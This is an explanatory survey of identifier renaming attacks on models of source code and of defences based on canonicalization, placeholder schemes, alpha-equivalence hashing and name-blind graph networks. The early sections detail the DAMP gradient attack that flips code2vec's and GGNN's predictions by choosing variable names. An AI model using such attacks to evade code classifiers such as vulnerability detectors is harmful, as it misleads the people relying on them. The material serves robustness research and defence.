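# Identifier anonymization and canonicalization in models of source code

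## Renaming attacks and what invariance means

Identifiers are the names programmers choose for variables, parameters, functions, methods and classes. Identifier anonymization replaces them with uninformative placeholders, such as var1 or func1, before a machine-learning model reads the code. Canonicalization does this by a fixed rule, so that any two programs that differ only in their identifiers become the same text. Models of code rely heavily on names, and changing just one name can often change a model's answer. Both techniques defend against this, but they also remove the information names carry about what the code is for.

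### Why renaming leaves behaviour alone

A compiler or interpreter first parses the program text into an abstract syntax tree, in which each node represents one construct, such as a loop, a comparison, or an assignment. Identifiers are leaves of the tree. The compiler then links every use of a name to its declaration, after which the name's spelling no longer matters. Renaming a variable at its declaration and at every use changes the labels on some leaves but leaves the shape of the tree and the links unchanged.

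OpenDSA's *Alpha-Conversion*, a chapter of an online computer science textbook, gives the example of a JavaScript function that takes a parameter x and returns 2 + x - y * x. Changing x to time or t throughout the function doesn't affect its behavior. This is called alpha-renaming, after a rule of the lambda calculus, and two programs that differ only by such a renaming are alpha-equivalent. The y is an external name because its value comes from outside the function, so renaming it only inside the function would disconnect it from its definition.

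The new name also must not collide with one already in use. Teaching material from the University of Utah gives the example of a function that takes an argument x, sets a local variable y to 10 and returns their sum. Called with 0, it returns 10. Renaming y to z is harmless, but renaming y to x makes the local variable hide the argument, and the function then returns 20.

Real languages complicate renaming. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) point out that a Python program can look up its own names from strings assembled at run time, so a purely textual renaming may break it. No algorithm can detect every such case, though programmers rarely write code like that. They also show that even a built-in function can be renamed if the program first reassigns it. For example, after the line `len, print = print, len`, a call to `print` returns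 a length. Without such a line, external names must stay unchanged.

### The tasks and the scores

*CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a widely used collection of benchmarks, includes most of the tasks on which researchers test these models. In code summarization, the model writes a comment in ordinary language for a piece of code. In code search, it finds the code in a collection that best fits a query in ordinary language. In clone detection, it judges whether two pieces of code do the same thing, or retrieves code that does the same thing as a given piece. In vulnerability detection, which *CodeXGLUE* calls defect detection, it judges whether a function contains a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

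Two further tasks matter for the attacks below. In function naming, the model is given the body of a function and predicts the name its programmer chose, which serves as a very short summary of the code. In variable misuse, one use of a variable is blanked out, and the model picks the correct variable from those in scope. A model that does this well can flag places where a programmer used the wrong variable.

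Papers on function naming usually report an F1 score. Precision P is the share of words in the predicted name that are right, recall R is the share of words in the true name that the model found, and F1 is 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. Classification tasks use the same formula, with P the share of flagged cases that are real and R the share of real cases that the model flags. For code search, the common measure is mean reciprocal rank (MRR). A query scores 1 if the right code comes first in the list, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/3 if it comes third, and MRR is the average over all queries. ROUGE-L compares a generated summary with a human one by the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model gets right in a single attempt; generated code counts as right if it passes the tests.

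ROUGE-L rewards shared words regardless of meaning, so a correct summary can score badly if it avoids the original identifiers. *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (2025) treats word-overlap scores as invalid once random strings replace the names, and uses a language model as the judge instead.

### Turning "sort" into "contains"

The standard illustration of the problem comes from *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019), which tests code2vec on a short Java method that sorts an array of integers by repeatedly swapping neighbours. Code2vec predicts a method's name by breaking the method into paths through its syntax tree and combining them into one vector. For the original method, it predicted "sort" with a probability of 98.54%. When Yefet and colleagues renamed every occurrence of the variable `array` to `ttypes`,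 it predicted "contains" with 99.97%. Renaming the variable to `mstyleids` produced "get" (99.99%), and `possiblematches` produced "indexOf" (86.99%). They had chosen these wrong labels arbitrarily, then searched for variable names that would produce them.

A renaming attack is a search for names like these. The search method here is Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs (DAMP). Training usually computes how the loss J, a measure of the model's error, changes as the weights θ change, and adjusts the weights. DAMP instead keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with the input.

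A name is not a quantity that one can nudge a little, so the attack needs a numerical stand-in. DAMP represents the variable's name as a one-hot vector v, a list with one position for each name in the model's vocabulary, holding a 1 at the position of array and 0 everywhere else. It then declares the attacker's label y_bad to be the correct answer for the code c and takes a step that lowers the loss:

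v′ = v − η ∇ᵥ J(θ, c, y_bad)

where η is the size of the step. The result v′ is no longer one-hot. It gives every name in the vocabulary a score, and the name with the highest score is the one that should push the model hardest towards "contains". DAMP renames the variable accordingly, checks that the new name does not collide with an existing one, and runs the model. If the answer has not yet changed, it takes another step from the new name. Against code2vec, Yefet and colleagues followed the two best candidates at each of two steps, which comes to at most six new names for a variable. An attacker who would be content with any wrong answer keeps the correct label in the formula and reverses the sign, so that the loss rises. Either way the attacker needs the model's gradients, or those of an imitation trained on its answers.

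Yefet and colleagues also attacked two models for variable misuse in C#. Both are graph neural networks, in which the elements of the program are nodes that pass numerical messages along edges. GGNN computes each message from the sending node alone, while GNN-FiLM also uses the receiving node. These models read names letter by letter, so DAMP builds new names from individual letters, and the results look like random strings. In one example, it renamed a local variable from destination to scsqbhj. This changed GGNN's prediction for a blank in a different method of the same program from the correct field, DestinationType, to SourceType. Both fields have the same type, so the code would still compile with this bug.

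Robustness in these experiments is the share of correctly predicted examples on which the attack fails. A targeted attack succeeds only if it changes the prediction to the attacker's chosen label. None of the models had any defence.

| Model | Task | Robustness, any wrong answer | Robustness, chosen wrong answer | Robustness to random names, any wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | function naming, Java | 6.00% | 10.39% to 82.80%, depending on the label | 34.10% |
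| GGNN | variable misuse, C# | 57.99% | 69.00% | 96.24% |
| GNN-FiLM | variable misuse, C# | 83.55% | 87.62% | 95.56% |

The rows don't rank the architectures, because the tasks and attacks differed. code2vec selects from about 200,000 method names, so a small change may be enough to switch its prediction to a neighbouring name, while the graph networks select from two to five variables. In variable misuse, DAMP could rename only an unrelated third variable, not the correct one or the wrong one targeted by the attack. The search also ran for three steps against GGNN and ten against GNN-FiLM. GNN-FiLM was more robust despite the longer search, which suggests a real difference between those two models. Yefet and colleagues suspect that GNN-FiLM relies more on program structure and less on names.

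The last column is perhaps the more worrying one for code2vec. Random names from the training vocabulary, with the same number of tries, overturned about two thirds of its correct answers. Yefet and colleagues also tried to force ten specific labels. For four of them, choosing the variable name with the largest share of its training occurrences under the desired label worked better than DAMP, the gradient-based attack. For "mergeFrom", this left the model 9.01% robust, against 10.39% under DAMP. code2vec had evidently learned which names go with which labels, and relied on that more than on the code around the name.

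### Later attacks and newer models

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, also search for new names, using Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a random walk that accepts or rejects each proposed change with a calculated probability. Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, reviewed 45 robustness studies from 2019 to September 2024 and found some form of identifier renaming in 86.5% of them, more than any other kind of change. Some of these studies apply a fixed or random renaming once, without a search. Others use gradients, or genetic algorithms that combine replacements and keep the combinations that most reduce the model's confidence. The replacements range from near-synonyms of the old name to strings of random characters.

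code2vec is a small specialised model, and large language models are much better at reading code. Some of them still stumble over names. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, asked 14 models to predict the output of short Python functions from the CruxEval benchmark, then renamed all the identifiers to names drawn at random from 50 popular Python projects. Nobody was searching for harmful names here. Gemini 3 Pro went from 99.24% to 98.37%, a difference that was not statistically significant, and GPT-5 Nano from 97.20% to 93.88%. GPT-5.2 fell from 99.24% to 75.75%.

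That last drop may not be due to names alone. In the same experiments, GPT-5.2's score fell nearly as much, from 99.12% to 79.61%, when Spiess and colleagues changed only the programs' inputs.

 

*Names Don't Matter* (2026) cites a larger loss from Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2026), who found that the performance of large language models on coding tasks falls by up to 70% under changes that preserve the code's behaviour. Renaming was only one of those changes.

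### Invariance and equivariance

Let x be a program, g a renaming, gx the program after the renaming, and f the model. The model is invariant if

f(gx) = f(x) for every program x and every renaming g.

It is equivariant if

f(gx) = g f(x) for every program x and every renaming g,

which means that renaming the input has the same effect as renaming the output.

Whether a model should be invariant or equivariant depends on the task. Renaming a function's variables does not change whether it has a vulnerability, so a vulnerability detector should be invariant, and so should a model that names functions. A variable-misuse model outputs an identifier, so it should be equivariant. If the correct variable was total and g renames it to var2, the correct answer becomes var2. Under the attack on GGNN, the model violated equivariance. Because g renamed only destination, which was not part of the answer,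 g f(x) was still DestinationType, but f(gx) was SourceType.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues define "every renaming" precisely by taking g from the group of permutations of all valid identifier names. A permutation never maps two different names to the same one, which rules out the collision in the Utah example. For a fragment of a program, g must also leave external names unchanged. But a defence has to cover legitimate alpha-renamings that no permutation of names across the whole text can produce, such as when two separate functions each have a variable i and only one of them is renamed.

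Pei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics*, use the same two equations for a different group, the reorderings of statements that leave a program's behaviour unchanged. Their construction also works for renaming. If the layers r that build the internal representation are equivariant and the final predictor p is invariant, then p(r(gx)) = p(g r(x)) = p(r(x)), so the whole model is invariant.

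### Making invariance likely, or making it certain

Training a model on renamed programs can make it more robust. The developer adds copies of the training examples with the original labels and new names, chosen either at random or by an attack. The model learns to give names less weight, though it can still use them where they help. But training can include only a tiny fraction of the renamings that the definition covers. A method with five variables and a vocabulary of 10,000 names allow about 10²⁰ different renamings, and an attacker needs only one that works. Pei and colleagues add that even training on every variant would guarantee nothing, since a trained model may still get its training examples wrong. Ordinary pre-training on large amounts of code gives no guarantee either. They found that CodeLlama, a large language model for code, changed its prediction of a function's name in 18%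 of cases after a harmless reordering of statements, though this result doesn't directly measure the effect of renaming.

The alternative is to remove the names. Suppose a preprocessing step c turns a program x and every renamed version gx into the same text, so that c(gx) = c(x). The model f then receives the same input both times, so f(c(gx)) = f(c(x)). This is invariance by construction, and it guarantees 100% robustness to renaming regardless of the model's weights, its training data or the attacker's skill. A measured robustness of 100% against DAMP is a much weaker result, since it means only that one search, with a limited number of tries, found no successful attack.

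The crudest version of c replaces every variable with the unknown-word token (UNK), which a model with a fixed vocabulary substitutes for words outside it. Yefet and colleagues tested this as one of their defences. It also erases which uses belong to the same variable, information that numbered placeholders preserve. Invariance to renaming can also be built into the network itself. According to *Names Don't Matter*, Ankner and colleagues (2023) developed a transformer that is provably invariant to the renaming of variables.

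The guarantee covers only the renamings that c or the network handles, so an attacker can still add unused code or reorder statements. It also ensures only that the answers stay the same, not that they are correct, since a model that labels every method "sort" satisfies f(gx) = f(x).

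## How a program's names are replaced with placeholders

A canonicalizer is the program that carries out the preprocessing step c. It works like the front half of a compiler, but instead of producing machine code, it prints the program again with placeholders in place of names.

### One function under two namings

The two Python functions below are alpha-equivalent. Each takes a list of items and a rate, multiplies every item's price by the rate, and returns the average, rounded to two decimal places.

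```python
def mean_price(items, rate):
    prices = [item.price * rate for item in items]
    return round(sum(prices) / len(items), 2)
```

```python
def f(x, y):
    z = [x.price * y for x in x]
    return round(sum(z) / len(x), 2)
```

Parsing gives two syntax trees of the same shape. It also removes comments and spacing, because Python's parser does not store them in the tree.

Next, the canonicalizer has to work out which declaration each use belongs to. Spelling is not enough for this. The second function uses x for its first parameter and also for the loop variable of the list comprehension, the expression in square brackets that builds a new list. In `[x.price * y for x in x]`, the last x is the parameter, because Python evaluates the collection before the loop variable exists. The other two are the loop variable. After the closing bracket x means the parameter again, so `len(x)`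 counts the items. Applying these scoping rules gives five declarations:

| Declaration | First function | Second function | Placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| the function itself | mean_price | f | func1 |
| first parameter | items | x | var1 |
| second parameter | rate | y | var2 |
| local variable | prices | z | var3 |
| loop variable | item | x | var4 |

The canonicalizer then decides which names may change. `round`, `sum` and `len` are built into Python, and `price` is an attribute of objects that other code creates. All four are external names, so they stay. Finally, the canonicalizer goes through the tree in the order of the text, gives each declaration the next free number when it first comes up, and prints the tree in a fixed layout. Both functions come out as:

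```python
def func1(var1, var2):
    var3 = [var4.price * var2 for var4 in var1]
    return round(sum(var3) / len(var1), 2)
```

A plain search-and-replace would have turned every x in the second function into var1, producing `[var1.price * var2 for var1 in var1]`. That code still runs correctly, but its text differs from that of the first function, so a model could answer differently.

Tools differ in how many names they replace. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, tested whether language models recognise code they wrote, and built a normalizer to remove stylistic clues. It removes comments, type annotations and docstrings (the descriptions at the top of functions), and renames local variables, parameters and nested functions to v0, v1 and so on. It keeps the names of top-level functions and classes because the benchmark's tests call them. The two functions above would therefore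 still produce different texts, because they would keep the names `mean_price` and `f`. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, also replace function names, and change the tests to call the new name. If a task includes an English description of the code that contains the function's exact name, they replace it there too.

The guarantee of a defence based on renaming covers only the names that the tool replaces. In Python, a caller may pass arguments by name, as in `mean_price(items=basket, rate=0.9)`, so a tool that renames parameters must also rename them in such calls.

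### Putting the real names back

If the model's answer is a label, such as "vulnerable", it needs no further processing, but if it contains placeholders, the canonicalizer uses its table in reverse to restore the original names. An answer of var3 becomes prices for the first function and z for the second.

Answers that contain new code are harder to translate. Suppose a model proposes to divide by the number of items inside the comprehension:

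`[var4.price * var2 / len(var1) for var4 in var1]`

In the first function this becomes `item.price * rate / len(items)`, as intended. In the second, `var1` and `var4` both translate to `x`, giving `x.price * y / len(x)`. Inside the brackets `x` is the loop variable, so `len(x)` takes the length of a single item. Translating safely requires detecting the clash and renaming the loop variable.

Some placeholders cannot be mapped back to a real name. A code-completion model may correctly predict that the programmer is about to introduce a new variable, but the table has no name for it. *A Simple Approach for Handling Out-of-Vocabulary Identifiers in Deep Learning* (Chirkova and Troshin, 2020) gives its completion models no credit for the first occurrence of an anonymized name.

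### Rules for choosing the placeholders

Numbering by first appearance is only one possible rule. The table applies five rules to a line of Python that Chirkova and Troshin (2021), in *Empirical Study of Transformers for Source Code*, use as their example:

`total_cnts[i][w] = title_cnt[i][w] + text_cnt[i][w]`

The row for type and scope assumes that the three counters are lists, i is an integer and w is a string.

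| Rule | Result | Same text after any renaming? | Shows which uses belong together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of first appearance | `var1[var2][var3] = var4[var2][var3] + var5[var2][var3]` | yes | yes |
| Random draw from a pool of 1,000 | `var341[var30][var89] = var785[var30][var89] + var453[var30][var89]` | no | yes |
| Frequency, most common name first | `var3[var1][var2] = var4[var1][var2] + var5[var1][var2]` | yes, if ties ignore the old names | yes |
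| Type and scope | `local_list_1[local_int_1][local_str_1] = local_list_2[local_int_1][local_str_1] + local_list_3[local_int_1][local_str_1]` | yes | yes |
| One shared token | `UNK[UNK][UNK] = UNK[UNK][UNK] + UNK[UNK][UNK]` | yes | no |

The frequency rule needs a way to break ties, since i and w each occur three times here and the other names once each. If it breaks them alphabetically by the original names, an attacker can change the placeholders by renaming identifiers, and the guarantee no longer holds. Breaking ties by first appearance avoids this.

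Placeholders that include a variable's type and scope come from *Embedding Java Classes with code2vec* (Compton, Frank and colleagues, 2020). For example, the Java line `int count = this.objCount;` becomes `int local_int_1 = this.field_int_1;`. The placeholder shows that the variable is an integer, so a model does not have to find its declaration. Renaming a variable does not change its type, so this information is safe to keep. But if the type is a class that the programmer named, the tool must replace the class name first, or that name will reappear inside the placeholder.

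The choice of numbering rule makes little difference to accuracy. In their 2020 paper, Chirkova and Troshin compared three rules in transformers, keeping the names that were frequent in the training data. Numbering by first appearance did as well as numbering at random, or slightly better, both in finding misused variables and in completing code. Numbering by frequency did as well as numbering by first appearance.

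A random draw also needs a pool with at least as many placeholders as the function has distinct names, or two variables must share one. Chirkova and Troshin prevented this by making the pool as large as the longest snippet. Enlarging it further brought no benefit. In one setting, the completion score for Python fell from 63.03% to 62.79% when the pool grew from 1,000 placeholders to 3,000.

Numbering placeholders by first appearance can reveal bugs that researchers plant artificially. In a correct function, the numbers first appear in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. Suppose a researcher anonymizes the function and then plants a bug by writing var4 where var3 should first appear. The numbers now first appear in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, and a model can find the bug from the numbering alone. Chirkova and Troshin therefore plant the bug first and anonymize afterwards.

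A model trained on canonical text also needs canonical text when it is used. *Names Don't Matter* includes an experiment on logical formulas whose symbols, like variables, are interchangeable. An ordinary transformer solved 95.62% of the test formulas. A second transformer was trained on data whose symbols always first appeared in the same order in the solutions. It solved only 41.57% of the ordinary test formulas because it had not been trained on any other order.

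### What a shared token destroys

With one shared token, every renamed version of a program gives the same text, so the model is invariant. Unfortunately, some programs that behave differently also give the same text. Chirkova and Troshin illustrate this with a line that opens a file and then tries to read from the wrong variable:

`with open(myfnm) as myfp: data = myfnm.read()`

`myfnm` holds the file's name and `myfp` the open file, so the line should end in `myfp.read()`. Numbered placeholders preserve the difference:

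- with the bug: `with open(var1) as var2: var3 = var1.read()`
- without the bug: `with open(var1) as var2: var3 = var2.read()`

If all the replaced names share one token, both lines become `with open(UNK) as UNK: UNK = UNK.read()`. A model that receives this text must give the same answer for both lines, so it gets one of them wrong no matter how well it was trained.

In the 2021 study, Chirkova and Troshin measured how much it helps models to have information about which occurrences belong to the same variable. In one task, the models had to locate the misused variable in a function and a place where the correct one occurs. With numbered placeholders, the Python model succeeded on 81.71% of the buggy functions. The researchers then removed the placeholders and kept only the type of each node in the syntax tree, which shows where a variable occurs but not which variable it is. Success fell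 to 32.44% in Python, and from 78.47% to 42.56% in JavaScript. Function naming hardly changed, with an F1 score in Python of 25.26% before and 25.25% after. So those models made no use of repeated variables when naming functions, even though the repetitions are part of what a function does.

A tool can also accidentally destroy this information by choosing a new name for each occurrence instead of for each declaration. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compares the two procedures on the output of Ghidra, which reconstructs source code from compiled programs. One procedure shuffles the identifiers once and applies the same replacements everywhere, which leaves the program otherwise unchanged. The other draws a replacement separately at every occurrence, so a variable may have one name where it is set and another where it is read. Only the first procedure is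 a renaming in the sense used here, although both may look like random renaming.

Compton and colleagues' second scheme replaces each variable with a random string of letters, such as FDGHSXJF, and uses the same string for that variable throughout a method. These strings are not in code2vec's vocabulary, so the model turns them all into UNK, and this scheme also gives every variable the same token.

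### Random placeholders are invariant only on average

Let c_r(x) be the text of program x after its names are replaced with a random draw r of placeholders. The draw ignores the original names, so x and any renamed version gx have the same possible texts with the same probabilities. The model's average answer over all draws is therefore the same for both. A single answer can still differ between x and gx, because they will usually get different draws.

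Computing the exact average is infeasible because even a function with only five names allows about 10¹⁵ possible draws from a pool of 1,000 placeholders. Averaging over a few dozen draws makes the answers steadier but not identical.

Drawing placeholders at random weakens the guarantee that renaming won't change the model's answer. Suppose the model is wrong on 2% of the draws for some program, and the tool makes a new draw every time. An attacker who submits 100 renamed versions has an 87% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, since 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87. Submitting the unchanged program 100 times would work just as well, because the attacker's choice of names has no influence. A test that counts successful renaming attacks would still record a success.

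*Names Don't Matter* makes the same objection to an earlier method that gives each interchangeable symbol a random vector instead of a random name: different random seeds can lead to different predictions. It measures the inconsistency by giving a model n renamed versions of one problem, undoing the renaming in each answer, and counting the number u of different answers that remain. The score, called alpha-covariance, is

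1 − (u − 1)/(n − 1),

which is 1 if all answers agree and 0 if they all differ. On logical formulas with five symbols, a model with random vectors averaged 92.98%, close to invariance but short of it.

### What the guarantee covers

Write x ~ y if the programs x and y are alpha-equivalent. A good canonicalizer c meets two conditions:

1. If x ~ y, then c(x) = c(y).
2. c(x) ~ x for every program x.

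Numbering placeholders by first appearance meets both conditions. It meets condition 1 because it depends only on the program's tree and the links between uses and declarations. Alpha-equivalent programs share these, so they get the same text. It meets condition 2 because it gives different declarations different placeholders and skips any placeholder that already occurs as an external name. The output therefore has the same links as the input and is a renaming of it.

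Any model h that reads c(x) instead of x is invariant because, by condition 1, it receives the same text for any two alpha-equivalent programs x and y. This assumes only that h always gives the same answer to the same text. If a language model samples its answers at random, its answers for x and y may differ, but their probabilities are the same.

Condition 2 gives the converse. Let f be any invariant function. Since c(x) ~ x, f(c(x)) = f(x), so f has the form h(c(x)) with h = f. The functions one can build on a canonicalizer are therefore exactly the invariant functions.

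The converse means that canonicalization discards only the names. Some model can compute from canonical text anything that another invariant method can compute, even if that method is a network with invariance built into its architecture. Training may still fail to find that model, and one approach may need fewer examples than another. Replacing names with a shared token meets condition 1 but not condition 2, so models built on it are also invariant, but none of them can tell the two file-reading lines apart.

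If an answer contains names, a table σₓ turns the placeholders back into the names of x, so the final answer is σₓ(h(c(x))). Renaming the program by g doesn't change c(x), but it applies g to each name in the table. The new answer is therefore g σₓ(h(c(x))), which is the old answer with the renaming applied. This makes the procedure equivariant, provided that the translation avoids clashes like the one with x above.

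The same proof would work for any broader kind of equivalence that had a canonicalizer. *Hashing Modulo Alpha-Equivalence* (Maziarz, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of 3 + x + 4 and x + 7, which always have the same value. But no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, so no canonicalizer can give all programs with the same behaviour the same text. It is useful to canonicalize only up to alpha-equivalence because a tool can decide it from the program's text.

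### Representations without names

A placeholder is still a name, and the tool has to choose it. De Bruijn indices, a notation from logic, avoid the choice. In the lambda calculus, λx. x + 1 is the function that takes x and returns x + 1. De Bruijn's notation drops the x after the λ and replaces each use of a variable with the number of other λs between the use and its own λ. Maziarz and colleagues give this example, with % marking an index:

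λx. λy. x + y * 7 becomes λ. λ. %1 + %0 * 7

In the expression λx.λy.x y, the nearest λ binds y, so y becomes %0. One λ lies between x and the λ that binds it, so x becomes %1. Two expressions with no free variables are alpha-equivalent (the same except for the names of their bound variables) exactly when they are identical in this notation, so the notation gives a canonical form.

Parts of an expression are more difficult. Maziarz and colleagues consider

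λt. foo (λx. x + t) (λy. λx. x + t)

in which λx. x + t occurs twice with the same meaning. With indices, the first occurrence becomes λ. %0 + %1 and the second λ. %0 + %2, because the second lies inside an additional λ. The opposite error occurs too. In

λt. foo (λx. t * (x + 1)) (λy. λx. y * (x + 1))

the two inner functions multiply by different variables, t and y, but both become λ. %1 * (%0 + 1).

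With de Bruijn indices, the same variable can appear under different numbers in different places, and the same number can stand for different variables. A model that reads code has to count λs to work out which variable a number refers to. Numbered placeholders give a variable the same name everywhere it appears, but an extra declaration near the top shifts all the later numbers.

Maziarz and colleagues wanted to find all alpha-equivalent parts of a large program quickly. Their method computes a hash for every part, which is the same for alpha-equivalent parts and almost certainly different for others. The difficulty is that λx. x + 2 and λy. y + 2 must have the same hash, while x + 2 and y + 2 must have different ones because x and y may have different values.

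One method summarises each part of a program in two pieces. The first is the part's shape, with a blank for every variable that the part does not declare. The second is a list of those variables and the positions where they occur. For x + 2, the shape is "blank + 2" and the list records x on the left. For y + 2, the shape is the same and the list records y on the left. Adding λx to the first expression or λy to the second removes the variable from the list and records the position "left" at the λ instead. Both lists are then empty, and the two summaries are identical.

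The summary loses nothing except the names of declared variables. Maziarz and colleagues prove this by writing a function that rebuilds an alpha-equivalent expression from it, which corresponds to condition 2 above. To save time, they replace the shape and the positions with hashes. They keep the list of variables itself, together with a hash of the whole list. That hash combines the hashes of the entries with exclusive-or, an operation that cancels out when applied twice, so the algorithm can update it in one step when it removes a variable. When two parts join, the algorithm adds the entries of the shorter list to the longer one. For a program with n nodes, the whole calculation takes time proportional to n(log n)². If the hash has b bits, two parts e₁ and e₂ that are not alpha-equivalent get the same hash with a probability of at most

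5(|e₁| + |e₂|)/2ᵇ,

where |e| is the number of nodes in e. For two parts with a million nodes each and a 128-bit hash, this is about 3 × 10⁻³².

*Hashing Modulo Context-Sensitive α-Equivalence* (Blaauwbroek, Olšák and Geuvers, 2024) reduces the time to n log n and recognises more parts of a program as equal. Maziarz and colleagues' method first gives every declaration a unique name. If a program contains the same function twice, with the parameter renamed x₁ in one copy and x₂ in the other, the method recognises the two functions as equal but treats the expressions x₁ t and x₂ t inside them as different. Blaauwbroek and colleagues treat the program as a graph in which each variable points back to its declaration, so these expressions also count as equal. However, the hash of a part then depends on the program around it, so a small edit can change hashes throughout the program. With the older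 method, a compiler can update the hashes locally.

A hash doesn't show what the code does, so it can't replace the text a model reads, but it can add information to it. Maziarz and colleagues suggest linking equal parts of a program in the graph a model receives. Blaauwbroek and colleagues used their method to build a graph of mathematics from Coq, a program that checks proofs, for use in machine learning.

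Hashes can also find duplicates in training data. Two functions that differ only in their names become the same text after canonicalization. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the model can score well through memorization. Chirkova and Troshin stress that removing duplicates is especially important when testing models on anonymized code. Comparing the original text misses these pairs, so deduplication has to compare canonical text or alpha-equivalence hashes.

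### Where renaming tools go wrong

The proof assumes that the tool links every use to the right declaration and replaces every name it should. Real tools often fail at one or the other.

The classic error is name capture, in which a new name collides with an existing one, as in the Utah example. To check how common this is in tools that generate code, Erdweg, van der Storm and Dai (2014), in *Capture-Avoiding and Hygienic Program Transformations (incl. Proofs)*, examined nine translators that turn descriptions of questionnaires into Java or web pages. Developers of the underlying programming tools had written most of the translators. Eight of the nine produced incorrect code after small changes to the names. Some failed when a question was called "container", because the generated code already used that name. Some of the errors stopped the Java code from compiling, but others gave no warning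 and caused the program to lose some of the answers instead of saving them.

An algorithm called name-fix corrects captured names by comparing two graphs, one for the original program and one for the generated program, with an arrow from each use of a name to its declaration. If an arrow from the original now leads to a different declaration, or if names from the original have become mixed up with names the tool invented, the algorithm renames the declaration responsible. It then checks again, because removing one capture can expose another. The same comparison works for a canonicalizer, whose input and output should have identical graphs.

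An early version of Barkhordar and Thapa's normalizer missed the parameters of lambda expressions (Python's short unnamed functions) and the names of nested functions. A later version broke imports inside function bodies. Such an import creates a local name, so a tool that renames all local names may turn `import math` into an import of a module that does not exist. They had to repeat 309 of 4,111 model judgments after the first repair and 58 of 5,396 after the second.

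Running the program's tests catches the broken import, because the program crashes, but misses the overlooked parameter, because code with an unreplaced name still works. For a defence, the overlooked parameter is the worse bug, because an attacker can still put any name there. A test can find it by renaming the input's identifiers at random, canonicalizing both the original and the renamed version, and checking that the resulting texts are identical. Shen and colleagues check that the syntax tree is unchanged apart from the replaced names. In one experiment, they also checked that every version parsed, compiled and was alpha-equivalent to the original.

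Renaming can break programs that look up names while running, and checking the syntax tree cannot rule this out. The Python expression `"{rate}".format(**locals())` inserts the value of the local variable whose name appears in the string. If the tool renames `rate` but leaves the string unchanged, the program fails. Shen and colleagues exclude code in which names affect behaviour in this way. Such a failure is unacceptable in a tool that returns repaired code to the programmer. It is acceptable in a vulnerability detector, which never runs the canonical text, though the detector may be wrong about what the program does.

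Some code cannot be renamed automatically because it does not parse. Four of the 3,084 solutions that Barkhordar and Thapa collected from language models did not parse, so they removed only the comments and docstrings from those. Compton and colleagues' tool failed on enough Java files to shrink the training set from about 15.3 million examples to 13.7 million. They trained an additional model on 13.7 million ordinary examples so that the missing data would not distort the comparison. When automatic renaming failed, Shen and colleagues completed it by hand.

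Skipping difficult inputs or waiting for someone to fix them is reasonable in an experiment, but a deployed defence can do neither. If it passes unparseable code to the model unchanged, an attacker can add a syntax error and choose the names freely. It could instead reject such code, or replace every unfamiliar word with a shared token, which loses information.

Incomplete snippets parse, but they don't show where some names are declared. In the last line of the example, `return round(sum(prices) / len(items), 2)`, `prices` could be a local variable declared further up or a global one from another file. Such names are common because many datasets consist of single functions cut out of their projects. Shen and colleagues normally leave them unchanged, which preserves the program's behaviour but also leaves the original names in the model's input.

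They also tested hiding external names. An added line such as `var5 = sum` gives the external function a new local name, and the rest of the code calls `var5`. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' swap of `len` and `print` uses the same kind of assignment. The original name still appears once, in the added line, and that line can affect the model. When Shen and colleagues added a similar block of unused code without renaming anything, GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, fell from 78.27% to 64.00% accuracy at matching code with descriptions. Three other models' accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

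## Network architectures that cannot tell names apart

A canonicalizer changes the network's input. The alternative is to leave the program unchanged and design the network so that it cannot use the spelling of names. Researchers have tested this idea mostly on logical formulas, which, like programs, have variables and scopes.

### Graphs that join every use of a variable

*Premise Selection for Theorem Proving by Deep Graph Embedding* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2017) introduces FormulaNet, a graph network that predicts whether a known statement will help prove a given conjecture, so that an automated prover has fewer statements to search.

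FormulaNet first turns each formula into a graph. For example, ∀x ∃y (P(x) ∧ Q(x, y)) means that for every x there is a y such that P is true of x and Q is true of x and y. Parsing it gives a tree with two leaves for x and one for y. FormulaNet merges the two x leaves into one node, draws an edge to each variable from the quantifier that introduces it (∀ for x, ∃ for y), and labels both variables VAR. The edges still show that ∀'s variable occurs under both P and Q, and ∃'s variable only under Q. FormulaNet works from the innermost quantifier outwards, so two different variables that share the name x get separate nodes. P and Q keep their names because they are constants, the counterpart of external names in a program.

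Every node starts with a vector that depends only on its label, so all variables start out identical. The nodes then exchange messages along the edges. At each step, node v updates its vector x_v to

F(x_v + (messages from v's neighbours) / d_v)

where d_v is the number of edges at v and F is a small neural network. After a few steps, the vector of a VAR node reflects where the variable occurs. The network combines all the node vectors into one vector for the formula, and a classifier makes the prediction.

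A network that cannot tell names apart can also lose other information. FormulaNet-basic, the simpler version of FormulaNet, ignores the order of arguments, so it gives the same output for ∀x ∃y (x < y) and ∀x ∃y (y < x). For the natural numbers, the first is true and the second is false, because no natural number is smaller than 0. The full version adds messages that depend on the order of arguments, and it reached 90.3% accuracy on the test set, compared with 89.1% for FormulaNet-basic. The best earlier model had reached 83%, and guessing would give 50%.

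Wang and colleagues trained FormulaNet-basic on four kinds of input to find out what the names contributed. They tested each trained model on ordinary formulas and on the same formulas with the variable names randomly shuffled.

| Input | Accuracy, original names | Accuracy, shuffled names |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, names kept | 89.7% | 82.3% |
| Tree, every variable called VAR | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Graph, names kept | 89.8% | 83.5% |
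| Graph, every variable called VAR | 89.9% | 89.9% |

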